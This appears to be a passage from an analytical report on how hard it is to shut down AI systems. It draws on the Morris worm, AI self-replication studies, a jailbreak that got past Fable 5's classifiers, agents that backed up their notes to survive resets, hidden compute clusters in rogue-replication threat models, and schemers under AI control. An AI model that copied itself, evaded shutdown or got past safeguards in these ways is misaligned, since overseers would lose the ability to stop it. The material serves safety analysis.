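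### What ended the worm

Restarting a computer removed the worm, which ran from memory after deleting its files from the disk. But another infected machine could soon reinfect the computer unless the weaknesses the worm exploited were also fixed. A copy that had been running for more than twelve hours cleared its record of the machines it had tried, so it could attack them again.

Berkeley's early patch closed the flaw in the mail program, but at 2:50 p.m. on 3 November Purdue found that the worm had reinfected patched machines. Staff at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, had known for more than twelve hours that the patch was not enough by itself but had not published this. That evening Purdue confirmed a simple way to block the infection, and Bostic sent out patches for both of the main flaws. The patches were damaged in transit, and many sites did not receive them until the next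 day.

By Friday evening, two days after the first reports, the worm was gone from most sites. Monitoring equipment still recorded infection attempts until early December, apparently from copies still running on the Internet. Those copies did little harm because most of the machines they could reach no longer had the flaws the worm exploited. People had stopped the worm by closing the routes it used to spread, without ever finding every copy.

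A two-day response was fast enough because the worm did so little on each machine. It destroyed no files, and the cost was mainly lost computer time and staff time, which the Harvard researcher estimated at between $100,000 and $10 million. Experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files, or changed them unnoticed for weeks. The same response would have come too late to prevent that damage.

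### The program and its author

The worm had no foresight, but its author, the Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris, anticipated that people would look for it and gave it several ways to conceal itself. It disguised its entry in the list of running programs and regularly replaced its process with a fresh one. A jury later convicted Morris of releasing it.

Morris seems to have anticipated one defence. The worm checked whether another copy was already running on the same machine, and if so, one of the two would eventually quit. An administrator could have exploited this by running a harmless imitation that told real copies to quit, but one copy in seven skipped the check and never quit. Spafford suggests that this exception may have been meant to defeat imitations, though he does not claim to know.

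Whatever its purpose, the rule backfired. Spafford thinks it was the main reason so many copies built up on each machine, which exposed the worm. Staff at Berkeley noticed it because their computer was unusually busy, and Princeton's main machine crashed within two hours of the first infection there. The worm might have gone unnoticed for longer if a less cautious author had left the rule out.

Morris had not provided any way to stop the worm. He phoned Andy Sudduth of Harvard, who sent the anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. By then, even Morris could only tell people how to defend themselves.

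An agent that does not anticipate shutdown can similarly carry out someone else's preparations. An attacker may have instructed it to copy itself and hide, or an engineer may have set it up to survive power failures. In either case, monitoring the agent's reasoning would reveal no plan to resist shutdown. The first premise of the argument therefore needs to cover the people who set up the agent as well as the agent itself.

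### How fast copies return after an incomplete cut

Suppose that the number of copies doubles every τ days, and that a shutdown removes a share *c* of them at once. If there were *N* copies before, (1 − *c*)*N* survive. After *t* days of renewed doubling there are

(1 − *c*) × *N* × 2^(*t*/τ)

copies. Setting this equal to *N* and solving for *t* gives the time until the old number returns:

*t* = τ × log₂(1 / (1 − *c*))

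The logarithm is the number of doublings the surviving copies need to restore the original number. They need one doubling after a shutdown that removes half of all copies, and about 3.3 after one that removes 90%, because they then have to multiply tenfold.

| Share of copies removed | Doubling every hour | Doubling every day | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 day | 3 days |
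| 90% | 3.3 hours | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| 99% | 6.6 hours | 6.6 days | 20 days |
| 99.9% | 10 hours | 10 days | 30 days |

Removing 99% of the copies instead of 90% adds only as much time as removing the first 90% did, although the last copies are usually much harder to find. If 2,000 machines are infected, which is in the middle of the Harvard range, a 99% cut leaves 20 of them, and only a cut of more than 99.95% leaves none. Without a list of the infected machines, nobody could know that none were left.

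The formula usually makes the prospects look worse than they are, because it assumes that survivors can always find new machines and spread as fast as before. In practice, vulnerable machines run out, and they run out sooner if defenders repair each machine as they clean it. The doubling time then grows, and once no vulnerable machines remain, the number of copies never returns to its old level. The copies of the worm that were still making attempts in December had nowhere left to spread.

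Repeated removal can also work where a single large cut fails. To stop the number of copies from growing, defenders need to remove a share of at least

1 − 2^(−1/τ)

every day. That is half of all copies if they double daily, about 21% if they double every three days and about 9% if they double weekly. A slow spread therefore gives people a choice between one very thorough shutdown and a modest effort that they keep up for weeks. A fast one leaves them little alternative to closing the route.

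### How an AI agent can be in many places without planning it

Agents can copy themselves for ordinary reasons. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests agents for self-replication, which it defines as deploying a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. In one scenario, an agent has to keep a service running smoothly as demand changes, and adding copies may be a sensible way to do that. In another, to free up resources, an automated process regularly scales down the services the agent has deployed. Comparing the two helps to show whether an agent is responding to interruptions or managing its workload.

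An agent often doesn't have to do anything to be copied, because its operators make the copies. Companies keep backups in several places, and much server software keeps a fixed number of copies running by replacing any that stop. If responders end an agent's process on one machine, this software may restart the agent on another within seconds. Responders have to switch off the restart mechanism first and then deal with whatever the agent left in storage, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when new agents picked up old keys.

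One model may also be working for thousands of customers at once. Closing one account may be enough if the problem comes from a single customer's agent. But if it comes from the model itself, every customer has the same problem, even though no agent has spread. As long as the model runs only on machines run by its developer and a few cloud companies, the developer and those companies can stop every copy, but doing so cuts off every customer.

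Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so the publisher cannot shut down every copy and usually does not know who has one. Removing the files from a website prevents new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies. Shutting down an operator's whole data centre can permanently stop an entirely reactive agent built on such a model. But if the fault is in the model, someone else with a copy can cause the same trouble again by giving it a similar task.

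### METR's 2024 analysis

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) considered what might happen if AI agents operated and copied themselves outside anyone's control. The agents would obtain money, legally or otherwise, and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. METR thought it might be impractical for authorities to shut them down once they had organised into hidden computing clusters.

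METR's argument depends mostly on the hidden clusters. The agents would have to set them up before the authorities start looking, and give each one different identities, suppliers and security habits so that finding one does not lead to the next. Underground organisations divide themselves into cells in much the same way, and they have often survived long and expensive efforts to eliminate them. But an agent that does not anticipate being stopped has no reason to make these preparations, so METR's conclusion applies to Nina rather than Tom.

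Sceptics could also question how easily the agents would get the machines. In 2024 a capable model needed expensive, specialised chips from relatively few suppliers, who could in principle check who was renting or buying them. It is less clear whether those checks would stop very patient buyers with good forged identities.

Agents without hidden clusters may still be hard to shut down, and the analysis does not rule this out. The Morris worm had no hidden clusters, yet removing most of it took two days and a good deal of luck. Its copies were hard to find because they were on other people's computers and nobody was in charge of looking for them. An agent built on a model small enough to run on ordinary devices could be as hard to find, even without hidden clusters.

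### Data centres and personal computers

The appendix on emergency shutdown in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* contrasts data centres, where shutdown is fairly simple, with personal computers, where it may not be feasible. Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the 2025 paper, which favours building the capacity for an international halt to dangerous AI development.

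The first task on the researchers' list is to find out which machines a rogue system is running on, for example through its network addresses. In the optimistic case, it has reached only a few easily located data centres. In the pessimistic case, many copies are running on household computers or on a botnet, a large group of hijacked machines under common control. The researchers think tracking down those copies might be "effectively impossible".

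The second task is to slow the spread. Cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work sites could verify that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an agent to obtain money and machines. Defenders could find and fix security flaws in advance, and governments could ask the public not to cooperate with rogue systems. Like the patches that stopped the worm, these measures make it harder for the software to spread. In the regrowth formula, they lengthen the doubling time, whereas a shutdown only reduces the number of copies.

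If neither finding the copies nor slowing them is enough, the researchers mention extreme measures: switching off parts of the electrical grid, using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and launching large-scale cyberattacks on the affected machines. They offer these as subjects for research and do not claim that any would work. Each would also disrupt a great many computers that had never run the AI system.

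The paper rates how ready various measures are. Monitoring or restricting chips in data centres, including with kill switches, gets the highest rating, which means that there is no technological obstacle. Monitoring or restricting consumer computers gets the lowest, which means that there is no working prototype or that important aspects of the measure are still undefined. Limiting the release of open-weight models also gets the highest rating, while making models that run only on particular hardware gets the lowest. These ratings are preliminary estimates, but they suggest that it is much easier to keep a model in places where people can switch it off than to recover it once it has left.

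### Replication tests in 2026

Palisade Research showed that current models can do what the worm did, at least under favourable conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), three open-weight models each broke into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a complete working copy of themselves there. The copies then did the same to further machines, in a chain of three steps. Earlier studies had shown models copying themselves only to machines they could already use. The paper concludes that cutting such an agent off at one point is not enough and that people must disable every copy, as the worm's spread also suggests.

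The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose within a year from about 5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 81% for Opus 4.6. Claude had no access to its own weights, so it installed an open-weight model instead of copying itself. The researchers had instructed the models to replicate, so the results show what the models can do but are little evidence of whether they would do it unprompted.

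Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade concluded that the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert not involved in the study, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the outcome to be much less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. An agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes to each new machine it took over, which is easy to notice. The Morris worm needed only a 99-line starter program to establish itself on each new computer.

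O'Reilly's objection is a good one for large models and well-run company networks, but it is weaker for small models on household devices, which Anthropic studied next. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could carry out many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count measures its size.) Only larger models managed the whole sequence. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the tests to do so. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers had removed some of the security steps, which made the tests easier than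 reality.

If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, with working replicators possible soon afterwards. These could run on cheap devices such as off-brand television boxes. Fifteen such boxes, at about $55 each, together ran one fairly large model, though slowly. A replicator of this kind would have no central point where it could be switched off.

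An AI replicator would probably spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If that means three days, the number of copies would take about 20 days to recover from a shutdown that removed 99% of them, and removing 21% of the copies each day would stop the growth. The Morris worm left much less time to respond in 1988. Zhou and Freeman also found a trade-off between speed and stealth, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. Each new infection would involve sending several gigabytes, so a replicator that spread faster would be easier to detect.

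Having enough time helps only if someone notices the infection and acts. The sites that fought the worm had administrators who noticed when a machine slowed down, while a television box may run someone else's software for months without its owner knowing. Some of these devices may never receive a fix. Even after the Morris worm, when customers were asking for a fix, several computer manufacturers had not supplied one more than a month later. There are also many such devices, and the Kimwolf botnet included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025, according to Cybernews.

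The worm could use only the routes its author had given it, so closing them was enough to stop it from spreading. An AI replicator would have another advantage because, as Zhou and Freeman point out, an AI model could work out how to use unfamiliar devices for itself. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Even a purely reactive agent could do this, so defenders might have to keep closing routes as the copies find new ones.

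Some replicators would be easier to stop. Anthropic also describes a kind that uses stolen credentials to get output from a commercial AI provider instead of carrying a model with it. All of its copies would depend on accounts that the provider could close without finding the infected machines, as long as it recognised the accounts and the software could not quickly steal more.

For replicators that do carry their own model, Zhou and Freeman recommend strengthening devices to make spreading harder, while preparing for a world in which such software is "here to stay". To stop it before they could repair the devices, people would have to cut the networks between them. The most extreme version of this is the worldwide disconnection that RAND has studied.

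## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and dependence on a model

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer, three days after releasing them. It did not have to find copies on other people's devices. Anthropic was obeying a US government order about who could use the models, and no agent had gone out of control, so the case is not evidence of how an agent reacts to a shutdown. It does show how quickly and bluntly a central provider can cut off a model that people are using, and how those people cope without it.

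### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked apparent requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

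Amazon contacted administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called again at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The models stayed up. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

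The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Providers can close individual accounts, but they can't cut off only one group of users unless their records show who belongs to it.

Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model answered until 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and was unavailable by 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order. Switching off a model does not have to take that long, since OpenAI can now cut off a research job in 35 seconds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still talking to the administration after learning that the export rules were coming, which may explain some of the delay.

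The withdrawal took about a day from Amazon's call, and deciding took most of that time. A day would have been too long to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which gained control of several clusters in about half a day.

The decision took so long because the two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response didn't seem to match the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the finding down, but other people can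 check its claim about the weaker models. If the claim is right, the withdrawal took away little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. A developer may spend hours disputing the case for switching off its own product, which gives an agent more time to act even if the agent did nothing to cause the delay.

### What users lost and what they used instead

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work stopped partway through and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand.

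Most users could switch to another model. Anthropic's other models stayed up, and the error message that ended Willison's test included an instruction to use one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. Cosmic makes website software that includes AI agents, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* describes how agents moved to Opus 4.8 automatically. If a model fails during a scheduled run, the agent logs the failure and skips that run, and the customer's website keeps working. Cosmic is advertising its product here, but the design is sensible and not hard to copy.

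The withdrawal was bearable mainly because the model was only three days old. Companies could go back to working as they had on 8 June, before the release. Nobody had had time to redesign a department around Fable 5 or lay off the people who had done the work. When Anthropic's statement described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", the company must have meant people who could use it, since few can have come to rely on it in three days.

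Automatic replacement has a drawback when a cut is meant to stop an agent, because the agent carries on under another model with the same task, credentials and notes. Cosmic's rerouted agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 came back, unless customers switched them. Replacement works well if the fault lies in the withdrawn model. But if the fault lies in the task, as it partly did when OpenAI set its agents impossible problems, the new model has the same reason to misbehave and may also have its predecessor's notes on how to do it. Companies therefore need separate controls for replacing the model and stopping the agent.

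On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. Perez describes this as a structured reopening conditioned on evidence. The reopening compares well with OpenAI's restart a week later, which left the model and its tasks unchanged.

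### Why people might decline to switch a system off

Suppose Fable 5 had been in service for five years and ran the payroll, answered customers and scheduled lorries at half the companies in a country. Anthropic could still withdraw it in an evening, but might well decide not to, or might bring it back before anybody had found the fault. This is the dependence objection, which challenges the fifth premise of the argument for coarse shutdown, that people are willing to carry out the shutdown. The objection holds even if the agent is as reactive as Tom and has no hidden copies, because it concerns what people need.

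Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the objection as a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job. Those that hold back fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, faster than banks and regulators can follow, and sell people a great many goods very cheaply. In one version, countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose their importance. Some people eventually ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on the companies to survive, "so no shutdown occurs". The companies go on to use up resources that people cannot live without.

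Critch stresses that no particular company or AI system drives the story. A group of friends walking to a restaurant will keep going if one of them wanders off, and that friend will probably catch up. Similarly, if a government shut down one automated company, competitors would take its customers and the web of companies would continue. Shutting down one data centre or one developer would therefore be too narrow a measure.

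The story is an illustration, and it involves more than dependence. By the end, the companies' facilities are also "well-defended", which is closer to resistance than the objection requires. But the governments give up on a shutdown because of what it would do to people, and that reason would apply even to a system with no defences.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains in more detail how people could get into this position. A firm that checks everything its AI systems do will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, so firms have a reason to hand over decisions as well as work. People influence the economy today largely because it needs them. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. Workers can also strike, and consumers can boycott. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose much of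 that leverage, and with it some of their ability to insist on a shutdown. A state that relied mainly on taxes from AI profits would also cut off its own income by shutting the systems down.

Once a job looks likely to be automated, employers stop training people for it and students stop choosing it, even before any AI system can do it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The supply of people who could take the work back may therefore shrink while dependence on AI is still growing, and a plan to "return to manual working" may rely on people who retired some years ago.

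*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people might not notice their loss of influence and coordinate to stop it. Economic growth would look healthy on the usual measures, and companies that profit from AI could spend some of their profits to influence politics and public opinion. The paper acknowledges that it offers no complete plan for preventing this.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This criticism is fair when someone uses the scenarios as evidence that nobody will interrupt AI, since governments and companies did so several times in 2026. But those interruptions lasted days or weeks and came when most users had alternatives, so they are weak evidence about a society that has no alternatives.

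Developers could also become dependent on a model. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a "catch-then-shut-down plan", under which developers stop using a model if they catch it trying to escape. A company whose income comes from one model, and whose engineers use that model to build the next one, would lose a great deal by following this plan. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers the possibility that developers will knowingly keep deploying a model that schemes against them.

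Companies are also building AI into services that are hard to suspend. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries, and that DXC Technology, one of the largest IT services companies, will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. A bank can manage for two weeks without a coding assistant, but perhaps not without the system that handles its payments.

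### How dependence raises the evidence people need

A small calculation shows how dependence works against a shutdown. Suppose a company suspects that its agent is about to do serious harm. Write *p* for the probability that the suspicion is right, *H* for the harm the agent would then do, *c* for what the company loses each day without the agent and *T* for the number of days it needs to investigate and restart. If a cut would prevent all of the harm, it is worth making when

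*p* × *H* > *c* × *T*

Dividing both sides by *H* gives the lowest probability at which the company should act:

*p* > (*c* × *T*) / *H*

Take a possible harm of £10 million. The company needs this much confidence before a cut makes sense:

| Daily loss without the agent | 1 day off | 1 week off | 30 days off |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 (light use) | 0.5% | 3.5% | 15% |
| £500,000 (heavy dependence) | 5% | 35% | Never |
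| £100,000 (heavy use, with a fallback that does most of the work) | 1% | 7% | 30% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them or on any action by the agent. A company that uses the agent lightly can justify switching it off for a week on a weak suspicion. A company that depends on it heavily needs to be about one-third sure, and people rarely have that much evidence in the first hour.

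Managers may also ignore harm to people outside the company. OpenAI's agents, for example, did much of their damage to Hugging Face. If nine-tenths of the £10 million in harm would fall on other people, a company that counts only its own losses will want ten times as much confidence before a shutdown. Even the company with a fallback would need to be 70% sure before a week's cut. A shutdown can also hurt outsiders, particularly those who share servers or networks with the agent, and a company may ignore that harm too.

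The same calculation comes up every morning while the agent is off. Each day costs another £500,000, customers complain, and the investigators still haven't found anything. The danger may not have changed, but the loss is certain and visible, so there is steady pressure to restart the agent before anyone understands the fault. A fallback could ease this pressure by reducing *c*, as could good records, which reduce *T* by helping investigators finish sooner.

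### The Pentagon's seven-month phase-out

Users' dependence helped to set the date of a cut-off in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official who was ready in mid-February to sever the relationship but said "there'll have to be an orderly replacement".

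On 27 February President Trump ordered the federal government to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) notes that military and national security platforms already used Claude widely. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. According to PBS, Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, which suggests that the government expected to need help from the supplier it was dropping.

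The six months were partly a bargaining tactic, since Trump told Anthropic to use them to improve its behaviour. The rules that followed are clearer evidence of dependence. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a memo of 6 March that gave commanders 180 days to remove the technology, with exemptions only for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists". This rule is reasonable for an army at war, but it meant the units most dependent on the model could keep it longest.

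Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition for operations in Iran. A Reuters report that month, carried by Air Force Times (2026), found that some staff were dragging out the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Others had gone back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

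Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. Palantir, which runs the military's Maven intelligence and targeting platform, had also built prompts and workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of its software.

The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the order and more than a month after the deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that several people told the BBC the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Anthropic's customers had lost Fable 5 in under five hours when Anthropic switched it off, and had to adapt afterwards.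 At the Pentagon, the users switched the products off themselves, although most of them did not want to.

Besides dependence, Anthropic's court challenge to the decision contributed to the delay. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* notes that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk only on 25 September. Until then, some staff could reasonably expect the order to be reversed. One federal agency's chief information officer told Reuters that the agency would go slowly for this reason, and contractors debated whether to remove Claude in a way that allowed a quick return. Keeping Claude easy to restore makes sense in a dispute over contract terms, but if the model itself were dangerous, it would also make it easier to bring the model back too early.

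The Pentagon's staff also had no reason to think that Claude was misbehaving, and they might have moved much faster if it had been attacking their networks. But the March memo did warn of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", and many of its recipients seem to have treated it as an administrative nuisance. People who rely on a system every day will often be the hardest to convince that it is dangerous, partly because they have seen it work well.

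### Fallbacks, substitutes and rehearsals

The usual reply to the dependence objection is that organisations can choose how dependent they become. They can keep a simpler fallback, use models from several suppliers, and practise working without any one of them. There is good evidence that some organisations do the first two, but almost none that any do the third.

The Pentagon did eventually move away from Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, who said in September that about 90% of the work had moved. He called relying on a single model a mistake and said the department now used several. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was defending his own policy, and his claim that Maven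 had switched months earlier seems inconsistent with what the BBC heard. But if he is even roughly right about the replacements, most of the disruption came from switching, and an organisation that had run two models from the start would have avoided much of it.

Lockheed Martin seems to have been in that position. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, Lockheed said in a press statement that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. This was only a forecast, but a plausible one. After the June withdrawal, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider how deeply they had built AI models into their tools and what they needed to do to keep operating, which suggests that many had not done so.

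Substitutes help only if they remain available when a model is withdrawn. In June the government restricted only one company's models, but OpenAI also delayed the full release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Users fell back on models slightly older than the best, with little difficulty. If researchers found a dangerous fault that all the leading models shared, perhaps because developers train them in similar ways, an organisation with four suppliers would lose all four at once and be as exposed as one with a single supplier.

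Some substitutes also make the next shutdown harder. A company that loses its model to a government order may sensibly decide to run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that nobody can take it away. But each company that does this reduces the number of users a central provider can cut off, and responders have one more place to search if the model turns out to be dangerous.

An organisation could rehearse a shutdown by switching the model off for an afternoon every few months and seeing what stops. None of the organisations in these two cases is known to have tried this, and the Pentagon's difficulties in March suggest that the Pentagon hadn't. A rehearsal would have shown which workflows had no replacement and which staff could still do the work in Excel. It would also give managers a measured value for *c* instead of a guess, which might make them more willing to act on a weak suspicion.

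An agent that loses its work in a rehearsal on the first Monday of every quarter could start preparing for the rehearsals. Some agents learn from interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot did, and OpenAI's agents started backing up their notes once resets had become common. Organisations can reduce this risk by rehearsing without warning the agent and by clearing what it has stored before they restart it. They could also leave the agent running and have staff work without it for the day, which tests the staff just as well and gives the agent no interruption to learn from.

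The Pentagon may also have lost less than an organisation that uses agents for everything would. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, because the department's general AI platform did not yet let staff build agents or connect the model to their email. The department took seven months to give up a model at that stage of adoption, when some staff still remembered how to do the work in a spreadsheet.

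## The October 2025 Amazon cloud outage and the cost to bystanders

Anthropic's customers and the Pentagon's staff had chosen to use Claude, but a coarse shutdown can also affect people who have never heard of the agent, because their bank or hospital shares a data centre with it. If a parent cuts the power at the fuse box to stop Tom's game, the freezer also thaws and his grandmother's stairlift stops halfway up.

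No cloud company is known to have switched off a whole group of data centres to stop an AI agent, so the best evidence of how much this would harm bystanders comes from an accidental outage. Early on 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, disrupted tens of thousands of organisations.

### How the fault spread

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and the fault was in us-east-1, the region in northern Virginia. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) describes it as the largest cloud region in the world. Many AWS services in other regions also depend on it for sign-in and other central functions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

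Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, a directory that gives them the network addresses of the machines that handle its requests. AWS runs several copies of a program that updates these entries automatically. One copy had fallen far behind and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left the entry empty, and the automation could not repair it. From 2:48 a.m. Eastern time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in the region found no address.

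Other services began to fail because they depended on DynamoDB. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, could not start new ones. Some customers in other regions could not sign in to the AWS management console until 4:25 a.m., and customers could not open support cases until 5:40 a.m. The support system had switched to another region as planned, but a faulty subsystem blocked legitimate users.

Because sign-in failed, a company that wanted to revoke an agent's credentials that night might have been locked out of the console it needed. Shutting down infrastructure broadly can disable the tools for stopping specific agents, so responders need access that does not depend on the systems they are shutting down.

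### Why recovery took longer than the repair

Engineers found the cause in under an hour and fixed the directory in under three. Full recovery took much longer:

| Stage of recovery | Eastern time | Since the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers identify the cause | 3:38 a.m. | 50 minutes |
| DynamoDB's addresses restored | 5:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min |
| EC2 can start new machines again, with limits | 8:28 a.m. | 5 h 40 min |
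| New machines get their network settings on time | 1:36 p.m. | 10 h 48 min |
| EC2 back to normal | 4:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min |
| Last data-warehouse clusters repaired | 7:05 a.m. next day | 28 h 17 min |

Much of the delay came from a queue in the system that manages EC2's physical servers. Each server needs a lease, a short-term registration that the system must keep renewing. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases ran out one after another during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, and the system stopped making progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers eventually cleared the queue by limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the management machines.

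New virtual machines could then start, but many had no working network connection because a backlog of network settings had built up. The backlog also disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines and drop any that fail a regular health check. AWS had started checking new machines before their network settings arrived, so healthy machines failed the checks. The load balancers kept dropping machines and taking them back until engineers switched off part of the automation. Companies that ran their call centres on AWS had trouble again that morning, and their callers heard busy tones or silence.

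Automatic repairs also made matters worse elsewhere. AWS's data-warehouse service tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but EC2 could not start the replacements, so the affected clusters were unusable while they waited. Lu warns of this kind of knock-on activity, which here happened on a large scale with no agent involved.

However, virtual machines that were running before the fault stayed healthy throughout. An AI agent on one of them could have kept working, provided it did not need DynamoDB or another failed service. The outage is therefore evidence of the harm a compute shutdown would do to bystanders, but it provides little evidence about whether a shutdown would stop an agent. A real compute shutdown would also have stopped the running machines, and all of them would then have had to restart through the system that had just collapsed under the lease renewals alone.

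### What the outage cost

Parametrix estimates that US companies lost between $500 million and $650 million in the outage. It monitors more than 7,000 online services and found that about 30% of them had some disruption. Parametrix sells insurance that pays out after short outages, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the losses. Its figure is still the most useful one available because it includes losses at companies with and without insurance.

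CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million, with the lower end more likely. It estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations, more than 2,000 of them large. The insured loss can be much smaller than the total loss. Most cyber policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours, according to Parametrix, and CyberCube expected some companies to decide that a claim was not worth the trouble.

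Other figures that circulated that week are much less reliable. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour* gives an estimate by Tenscope, a design agency, that covers eight companies, with Amazon accounting for $72.8 million of the $75 million. Over a year, Amazon's share comes to $638 billion, which matches its total sales for 2024, so the estimate seems to assume that Amazon sold nothing anywhere during the outage. Storyboard18's *Major AWS outage caused 'hundreds of billions' in financial losses* (2025) takes its figure from the chief executive of Catchpoint, an internet monitoring firm. The US economy produces somewhat over $80 billion of goods and services a day, so even $200 billion would be more than two days of the country's output.

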